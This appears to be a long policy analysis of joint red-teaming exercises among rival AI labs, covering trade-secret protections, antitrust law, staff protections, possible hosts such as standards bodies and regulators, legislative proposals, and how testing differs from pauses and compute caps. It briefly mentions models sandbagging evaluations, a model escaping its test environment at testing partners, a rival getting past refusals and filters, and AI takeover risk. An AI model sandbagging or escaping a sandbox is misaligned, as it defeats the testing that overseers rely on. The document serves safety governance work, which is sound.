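A rival could learn four commercially useful things from a joint red-teaming exercise. Labs can protect each one, but every protection makes the test worse in some way.

| What the rival could take | Possible protection | Cost in rigour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers and written reasoning to train its own model on | Testing on the developer's machines, limits on volume, deletion afterwards | Weaker elicitation, and fewer records for checking a disputed finding |
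| Signs of how the developer trained the model | Separated staff, no token probabilities or internals | The most skilled people stay out, and rare abilities are harder to find |
| Abilities the developer has not announced | Tests restricted to the risk that set off the trigger | No open search for unlisted dangers |
| The launch date | A neutral intermediary who schedules tests of unnamed versions | Testers may attack a version that differs from the product |

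Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI's list of publications, *Research and releases*, includes a post on a coordinated campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning. Evaluators also want that reasoning, since it may show that a model is sandbagging. A developer could have a neutral group read the reasoning and give the rival lab testing the model only the final answers. The rival would then know less about why an attack had failed.

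A limit on volume would also hinder serious cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's estimates of what models could do rose steeply as the token budget increased to 50 million per task. Sixty runs of one task at that budget come to 3 billion tokens, though the model would read many of these rather than write them. A limit tight enough to prevent distillation might make the model look much weaker than it is.

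If the rival works on the developer's machines, the developer can let it use all those tokens and still stop it from copying them in bulk. This is also safer. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that the test setup at two outside testing partners had let model activity go beyond the intended boundaries. But the rival would have to do without some of its own tools or let the developer see them. The developer could also watch every attack as the rival typed it. A neutral group could protect the rival's methods by holding the logs until the separate phase of the exercise ends.

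In the agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly negotiated in 2026, each would have promised not to keep the other's data. Deleting data is easy, but it destroys evidence that would be needed if the developer later denied that an attack worked, so the coordinator should keep the only copy. Deletion also doesn't remove what people remember. Charnock and colleagues warn that even independent evaluators who work for several labs could pass on know-how by accident.

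Separating staff is a better way to deal with what testers remember. The rival's testers would not help train its models, and would wait some months before moving to that work. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "cool-off periods" of this kind for outside assessors. But a rival's training staff probably know the most about bringing out a model's full ability, so excluding them removes much of the reason for inviting a rival.

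The strictest protection is to have an intermediary run the rival's attacks and report only whether they worked. This hides nearly everything, but a red-teamer normally reads each answer, notices where it was equivocal and adjusts the next prompt. Without the answers, the rival's testing is closer to running a fixed list of prompts.

A reasonable compromise would be to give the independent group AL2 or AL3 and let rivals fine-tune and attack the model on the developer's machines, where they could see its answers but not its token probabilities or internals. This would use the rivals' main strength and expose relatively little about how the developer built the model. The notice that starts the exercise would still reveal to rivals that the developer has a model with, say, unusual ability in biology, and a lab that learns it has fallen behind may speed up.

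### Findings, standards and delays

Trade secrets belong to the developer, which can agree to share them. Competition law also protects customers, so the labs' consent alone doesn't make the sharing lawful.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing its effects on competition case by case. They treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without weighing those effects.

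Sharing safety findings carries the least risk under competition law. If a coordinator tells five labs that a certain phrasing gets past their filters, each lab still decides for itself what to fix and when to sell its models. The main danger is sharing other information along with the finding, such as a new model's launch date or price, which could help the labs coordinate their launches or prices.

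Agreeing on a test standard is riskier because the labs commit themselves to a common rule. If they agreed that every frontier model must go through a biology trial costing a hypothetical $5 million, the trial might be worth the money, but established labs could afford it more easily than a startup. The lawyers and economists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) disagree about this. One thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within existing law, while another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Labs could reduce the risk by publishing the standard, letting smaller companies help write it and leaving each lab free to do more than it requires.

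An agreement to delay a product carries the most legal risk, because customers must wait for something that competition would have brought them sooner. A good motive may not be a defense. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding, which it had defended as necessary for public safety. One of the Chamber's contributors argued that this case may bar courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

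The labs' agreement on a joint exercise should therefore leave out the release decision. The lab whose model is tested would read the findings and decide alone, or a regulator would decide. Tang's version, in which the lab keeps working while its rivals attack the model, is easier to defend than an agreement to pause. But a promise to rivals not to release a model during a four-week test is itself a short delay, so the labs should fix its length in advance, and no rival should be able to extend it. A legal duty to undergo the test would be safer still, since each lab would be obeying the government instead of bargaining with its competitors.

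### American law in 2026

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that on September 18 four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, so they do not rely on leaked documents.

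Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both statements as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. These allegations concern pace rather than testing, but they could easily lead a cautious lawyer to advise against asking for permission, or against meeting rivals at all.

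The federal government has shown little sympathy for a broad waiver. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they still want structured talks on safety.

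Joint testing may not need an antitrust exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis from September, argues that existing routes leave labs more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the Chamber's contributors also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. To find out whether an agency would challenge a plan, a lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion.

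Just Security points out that these procedures often take months, which is too long when a lab has 30 days to give outsiders access. The labs could avoid this delay by asking once, in advance, about a standing procedure for all later exercises.

General guidance is also limited. The two agencies withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into a replacement on February 23, 2026 (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, 2026). The FTC asked for comments on sharing information and data, among other topics.

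A narrower proposal in Congress is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), it would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate defences against defined national security risks. The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove that it qualified. House Rules Committee (2026) documents include a similar text from June, under which the company would have to show that it acted in good faith and "exclusively" for a permitted purpose. A lab that also wanted to learn about a rival's progress might struggle to meet that test. PolicyRisk adds that the Attorney General could still seek injunctions, and that the bill would not protect price-fixing or dividing up a market.

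If the bill passed, it would probably cover a warning about a jailbreak that helps foreign hackers. It might cover the joint search for that jailbreak, depending on how courts read "defensive measures". Nothing in its sponsors' description suggests that it would protect an agreement to hold back a model.

A 2015 law already provides similar protection for cybersecurity by letting companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. ArcaMax reported in June that the law's long-term renewal was stuck, partly because of objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

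Legal uncertainty already seems to discourage cooperation between labs. Just Security blames fear of antitrust law for the lack of a coordinated response to distillation campaigns, even though the labs share an interest in stopping the attackers. They have much less to gain from helping to test each other's models, so the same fear could deter them more from joint testing.

### European law

The EU has a comparable rule in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but its wording is less favourable to a joint delay because it lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among its examples of prohibited conduct. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Joint testing could meet those conditions more easily than a joint delay,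 since the labs would still compete on everything else.

The European Commission has punished companies for cooperating on technology even when they broke no safety or environmental rule. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. The Commission objected to that agreement, not to all of their technical cooperation. Labs that agree on a safety standard should therefore treat it as a minimum and never promise each other not to exceed it.

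The EU's code of practice does not give labs a general permission to coordinate. A company can give evaluators "appropriate" access without agreeing anything with a competitor, so complying on its own is much safer than making a private pact. Two labs that used the code to align their launches would still be subject to Article 101.

### Protecting testers and staff

Attacking a commercial model usually breaks its terms of use, and the leading labs also forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. A tester without written permission risks a ban, a lawsuit and possibly a claim under computer misuse laws. The permission should name the accounts, model versions, dates and types of attack, and the developer should promise not to sue anyone who stays within those limits. The developer can't authorise attacks on other people's computers, so the contract also has to settle who pays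 if a model escapes from the test environment, as happened at OpenAI's two testing partners.

The developer's own staff need similar protection when they talk to outsiders. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

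The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They believe that they stayed within their jobs when they dealt with outsiders. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and they say OpenAI was still writing its policies for such work during the investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable and, according to the letter, kept managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing documents and understood that senior people supported the work.

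According to the letter, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked for that access to be removed when it was no longer needed, and, after accidentally opening a sensitive message, reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

The public can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence, and the researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct well. Clear written rules on outside contact would have helped in either case, because OpenAI could point to any rule that Korbak or Balesni had broken, and the two could defend themselves if they had kept to the rules. The researchers ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and they worry that former colleagues are now afraid to do so.

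Five weeks later, OpenAI announced assessments with written terms, including one on conversations with staff. Apollo Research, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it can't publish information from such conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. The rule covers what an assessor may publish, but employees also need to know what they may tell the assessor.

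For a joint exercise, the developer would have to name the staff who may talk to each team, list the subjects and documents they may discuss, and say who approves anything else and how quickly. Conversations with a rival's testers need tighter limits than those with the independent group, and should exclude prices, customers and launch plans for antitrust reasons. Staff also need an emergency route to the coordinator, since an engineer in the invented lab's exercise might see a model escaping its sandbox on a Saturday night, when the person who normally approves outside contact is asleep. They should be promised that nobody will be punished for using this route in good faith.

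## Who would run the exercise and who could require it

Who employs the coordinator largely determines whether a lab can refuse to take part. The labs could organise the exercise themselves by contract, or leave it to an industry body, a government testing institute or a regulator with power over releases.

| | Private contract | Industry body | Government institute | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
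| Authority | Each lab's consent | Membership rules | Voluntary agreements | Law |
| Funding | Each lab pays for its own work | Mostly the labs | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, or fees on labs |
| Technical capacity | High, from the labs' own staff | High if it can match the labs' pay | Strong in some areas, short of people | Has to hire or borrow experts |
| Independence | Low | Doubtful while labs pay | Good from labs, weaker from politicians | The same |
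| Sanction for refusal | None before signing, damages after | Loss of membership or certification | None | Fines or a blocked release |

A contract is the quickest option because two companies can sign one without waiting for a legislature. But either company can refuse, and the deal that OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated in 2026 apparently did not go ahead. A lab that expects an embarrassing result has the least reason to sign.

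### The planned standards authority

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

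Under the plan, a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored above set levels on the body's benchmarks. At first, its developer would submit it voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Labs would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and withhold them from the labs. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger seemed serious enough. The essay does not propose that rivals attack each other's models.

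Hassabis wanted the body to start work "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within a week the Trump administration was considering something similar, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The SEC would have overseen it. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) points out that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation.

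That plan stalled. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against it, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved.

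The three companies went ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had been reported by early December, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

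According to 李, the authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The reported functions do not include joint red-teaming by rival labs, though a body that already brings the labs together could add it fairly easily.

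The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the American government's testing centre, which already does some testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more. If both bodies tested the same model with different budgets and got different answers, its developer would cite the more reassuring one. The two bodies could prevent this by agreeing in advance to treat a threshold as crossed if either test shows that it was.

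Staffing such a body with independent people may be difficult, because few people know enough to do the job and many of them already have ties to a lab or to an evaluator whose work the body might have to accredit. For example, the working group's list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group may not have approached everyone on the list.

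The comparison with FINRA also leaves out FINRA's main power, which is that it can put a firm out of business by expelling it. American law requires almost all brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, whereas a lab that left the Standards Authority could go on selling its models. Even with this power, FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn cites a former enforcement chief who called its fines too low, and a consultancy, SLCG, which found that FINRA labelled no high-risk brokerages "restricted" in the first year it could do so. SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. It works for firms that bring cases against brokers, so it has some interest in finding failures, but the absence of any labels is still hard to dismiss.

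The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares labs that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends using only neutral money to fund the writing of standards, while the labs pay for shared testing equipment. A joint exercise could follow the same split. The labs would supply computing power and attackers, and people they do not pay would decide what counts as a successful attack and how severe it is.

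### Government institutes

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have no model to sell and can work with classified information. The British institute has also built some of the hardest publicly described tests of AI hacking. Either could probably coordinate a joint exercise sooner than a new organisation, if the labs agreed.

They cannot make the labs agree. The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this weakness in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither that the institute will get a model before release nor that anything will be done if it and a company disagree about the model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to halt their deployment.

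An institute also depends on the politicians above it. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that some believe the centre had lost influence in disputes within the administration. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post, Colin Burns, because he had worked at Anthropic. Refusing to hire former lab staff avoids one conflict of interest but excludes many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

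Security is one argument for having a government institute run the exercise. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with access to every lab's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A joint exercise could leave the models on their developers' machines, but the coordinator would still hold a record of every attack that worked. A government institute has more experience guarding this kind of information than an industry association.

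### A regulator with power over release

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would have to undergo technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts this with Hassabis's plan, which would begin with voluntary participation, whereas Amodei wants the power to block releases from the first day.

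The FAA had all the legal power it needed to regulate Boeing but relied on the company for expertise. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other. An AI regulator would face the same shortage of expertise, which testers from rival labs could help to fill.

The American government already has a crude version of this power. In June it used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline before anyone had settled how serious the reported flaw was. A regulator with a standing test would at least have had a result on which to base the decision.

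The best way to combine these hosts is probably for a government institute to coordinate the exercise, rival labs and independent groups to attack the models, and a regulator to require participation and decide about release. The labs would then never have to agree among themselves to delay a product, which is where they face the greatest legal risk under competition law.

### What existing rules require

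No existing rule requires a lab to give rivals access to its model, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not require testing by any outsiders. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can check their claims (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A company could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

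The EU's code of practice goes further by committing each company that signs it to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for serious risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The company may skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. This makes outside testing close to a default duty, though the company makes the first judgement about whether an exception applies.

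Developers must obey the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Under the Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, fine its developer and, in serious cases, restrict the model or take it off the market. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

No law backs the White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models, did not sign. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers as technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) criticizes the terms, summarizing them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police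 yourselves," in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. According to Stan, they then agreed that by December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

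The auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Oddly, the auditors also arrive a month before the standards are due. Each company's standards are internal, so an auditor who checks a company only against them might confirm that it followed its own rules without learning whether its model is dangerous.

### Proposals for a legal duty

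Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that would oblige developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and to engage external evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that, within six months of the rules taking effect, each developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from shopping for the most lenient one. Assigning evaluators is better than letting each lab choose its own, and a coordinator could use the same system to assign red teams.

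*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) expanded the plan in November to five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside labs, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Requiring outside testing would go well beyond SB 53, but the principles do not include testing by rival labs.

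*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were working in September on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that they were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The results of a joint exercise would be good proof, but a company might offer its own test reports and argue that these were enough.

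A House bill from July covers a later stage. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Officials could use that power after a failed exercise, but they would still need somebody to run the exercise. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is interested in a federal testing role.

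The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak federal rule on testing could leave less outside scrutiny than there is now. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar imbalance in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which covered the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessments. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and government-written standards, with states free to add their own.

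*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would put the government in charge of nearly everything. The paper's text names no author, so readers cannot tell whose interests or experience shaped it. It proposes a common hazard scale, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Scientific, defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards for each, and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

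Large developers have also started to accept some compulsion. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called in December for mandatory government testing at "the true frontier" before release, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. OpenAI wants stronger public institutions to carry out evaluations before deployment.

These rules and proposals differ most in what brings the duty into effect.

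| Rule or proposal | What brings the duty |
| --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Computing power (more than 10²⁶ operations), with the fullest duties for companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue |
| EU code and AI Act | Mainly computing power (more than 10²⁵ operations), but the Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities |
| White House accord | A company's signature |
| Hassabis's standards body | General capability, measured by benchmarks |
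| Anthropic's June framework | Being among "the most capable models" |
| Amodei's November principles | The list itself gives no measurement, though the speed limits concern a capability, AI that improves itself |
| Senate draft | A demand from the commerce secretary, for the proof of reasonable steps |
| House bill | A judgement that a model is risky |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | The model's hazard level |
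| Microsoft's proposal | Being at the "true frontier" |

Only the hazard scale ties the duty directly to danger, as the uplift threshold in the invented case does. The scale has no levels yet, and defining them would mean solving all the measurement problems that led companies to leave numbers out of their own policies. Hassabis's benchmarks would be easier to set up. They would also be harder to dodge, because labs advertise high general scores but have a reason to hide high scores on making weapons. However, a general score can miss a model that is dangerous in only one field.

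### Evaluators inside labs

Several of these plans would place evaluators in the labs permanently or for long periods. Earlier in the autumn, Amodei asked companies to give such evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun to do so. OpenAI's six-week pilot with Transluce is a shorter version. Both companies invited the evaluators and could stop doing so.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a dedicated team of federal examiners at each company developing the most advanced models. The examiners would have a right to be there and full access to the company's facilities and models. They would review safeguards while the company was still building them. The paper borrows this arrangement from the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. It would limit the examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation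 and business decisions.

An examiner working inside the lab could solve several problems that a joint exercise cannot. The examiner could see that the lab had halved the token budget for a test, and could declare that a result had crossed the threshold when executives would rather rerun the trial. The examiner could also confirm during the exercise that the red teams were attacking the same version that the lab uses, and check afterwards that the lab had installed the fix. Examiners would also see models in internal use, which a rule tied to release would miss.

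But a team of embedded evaluators is small and unlikely to match a rival lab's attackers. Evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers for years may also start to share their assumptions. Rotating them every year or so would help, though some expertise would be lost. Embedded evaluators therefore look like a good way to run the trigger and check the repairs, while the joint exercise still supplies the attacks.

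### Smaller and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails. The dispute is over "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 李 reports the same worry about the Standards Authority, that it could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

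The worry is reasonable because a trial's fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A compulsory $5 million biology trial would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.025% of that revenue, but would cost a startup with $20 million in revenue 25%.

Defenders of these schemes reply that the duties apply only to highly capable models. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, and would put open-source representatives on the board. This addresses much of the complaint about cost, but a developer has to measure its model to know whether it is exempt, and good measurements are expensive. A sensible rule would use computing power or cheap general benchmarks to decide which developers must measure dangerous capabilities. The results of those measurements would then determine who must undergo red-teaming. The host could run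 the first dangerous-capability test free for small companies.

A harder problem is where to set the threshold for a "frontier" model as AI improves. Hassabis would update the benchmarks regularly. If the threshold rises with the best models, small developers will stay below it, but so will future small models with the same dangerous capabilities as today's large ones. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen is still dangerous when a competitor's model is better at it. If the threshold stays fixed, it will keep covering dangerous models, but before long it will cover small companies too. Policymakers can promise to spare small developers or to cover every dangerous model, but probably not both for long. Raising the threshold would be justified if defences improved, for example through stricter screening of DNA orders, but not just because the leading labs had made progress.

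Developers of open-weight models have a further reason to object, and some of them are already close to the frontier. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If such a model failed a joint exercise, its developer could not add a filter and have it tested again, because users who download the weights can remove the filter. This is a real difference in risk, and it would make the exercise a heavier burden for open labs, which would in many cases decide not to publish after failing a test that would lead a closed lab to repair its model.

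The exemption does not resolve Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the Standards Authority's first round of assessments, but its standards may apply to them later. They would then have to follow rules that three competitors wrote, unless the authority gives them a say from the start. Giving outsiders a majority on the board and publishing draft standards for comment would both help. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry, though the Council on Foreign Relations notes concern that such a board can still drift from the public's priorities.

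### Developers that stay out

Outsiders can still test some of what a non-participant builds. They can attack a released model through its public interface, or download an open-weight model and examine its internals without permission. This gives them more access to the finished model of an uncooperative developer that releases its weights than most evaluators get to a closed model from a cooperative developer. They can warn hospitals or software companies about what they find, but they cannot make the developer fix it. They cannot test a closed model that its developer uses only in-house.

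Governments could push developers to take part without passing a general licensing law, for example by refusing to buy models that have not been through the exercise. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would require independent testing of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Defence contracts are valuable enough to attract some companies, but a developer that sells only to consumers could ignore a purchasing rule.

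Foreign developers are harder to compel. If the United States made passing a test a condition of access to its market, the rule would bind any foreign company that wanted American customers, but not a government that built a model for its own army. Kahn compares such a rule to the approval of medicines, where regulators in many countries rely heavily on the American regulator's decisions. The problem is greater for Britain, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027.

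On September 22, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reported. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Either country could use the hotline to warn the other about a jailbreak that works on both countries' models. The hotline would not give testers access to foreign labs, and neither government is likely to want the other's testers in its country's labs.

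The effect of one lab staying out depends on which lab it is. Suppose five labs can build a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing one with a serious flaw that nobody has caught. Suppose also that a joint exercise cuts this to 2% for each lab that takes part. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the labs' failures as independent. With no exercise, the chance of at least one such release is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. It falls to about 10% if all five labs take part and about 17% if one stays out, so a scheme with four members still removes most of the risk.

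But the lab that stays out may well be the least careful. If its own chance is 30%, the total with the other four taking part is about 35%. An exercise that removed every flaw from the other four labs' models would still leave the 30%. A rule that brings in the last lab is then worth more than any improvement to the tests.

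## How this differs from a pause or a cap

A pause or a cap slows development directly, while a joint red-teaming exercise doesn't make any lab slow down. A pause halts training or release for a fixed time or until a condition is met. A cap limits computing power, capability or rate of progress. Even if every lab joined the exercise, including the least careful one, each could keep training its next model while rivals red-teamed its current one.

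In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes evaluating risk (tracking and forecasting how dangerous a line of AI development is) from restraining capability (holding that development back when safety requires it). Pre-release testing and joint red-teaming are ways to evaluate risk, while pauses and caps are forms of restraint. A government could know from tests that a model was dangerous but have no power to stop its developer, or it could stop every developer without finding out whether the danger was real.

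| | External challenge | Pause | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What starts it | A test result at or above a threshold | A date, an incident, a failed test or an agreement | A law or agreement, which then applies all the time |
| What must stop | Nothing, unless a separate rule delays release | The training, research or releases that the pause covers | Anything above the limit |
| What ends it | The end of the test period and a written report | A date, or proof that a condition is met | A decision to raise or remove the limit |
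| What people learn | Which attacks work and which safeguards hold | Whatever researchers study in the meantime | How labs use their computing power, but little about danger |
| How outsiders check compliance | Testers confirm that they got the agreed access | Inspectors look for hidden training runs | Auditors check computing records, or evaluators test capability |

People disagree most about how much researchers would learn during a pause. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an older essay, argues that safety research needs strong models to study. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. The argument is weaker now, because researchers in a pause that began today would still have models that can take over a simulated company network, and nobody understands those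 models well. But they wouldn't learn about problems that appear only in stronger models.

### What a cap could look like

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap that auditors could check without measuring danger. Each lab would regularly report how it uses its computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the report. In the paper's example, a lab devotes 64% of its computing power to research on making models more capable, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, including safety. Under the cap, these shares become 19%, 51% and 11%.

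Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to agree on something more durable.

This cap avoids most of the problems with capability tests, including weak elicitation and sandbagging, but it has accounting problems instead. A lab could classify a project as customer service even though the same work also made its next model stronger. The cap also loosens as technology improves. A lab that cut capabilities research from 64% to 15% of its computing power would be doing as much of it as before once its effective computing power had grown about 4.3 times. The cap would also restrict harmless research as much as dangerous research, because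 an auditor who counts chips can't tell them apart.

### Being tested and having to pass

In the invented case, a rival got past the lab's refusals and filter in the second week of testing. If the lab's only duty is to be tested, it has met that duty once the testers have had their four weeks. The successful attack is evidence for whoever decides about release, but the lab can carry on unless another rule prevents it.

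If a lab must pass a test before proceeding and it fails, it must stop until it passes a retest. That requirement is a conditional pause, even if its supporters call it testing.

The length of the delay depends on when the lab has to stop work. If it must stop at the threshold and wait for a pass, every crossing delays it by at least four weeks. If it only has to stop after failing a test, a lab with good safeguards loses no time, but it may spend those four weeks making a dangerous model stronger.

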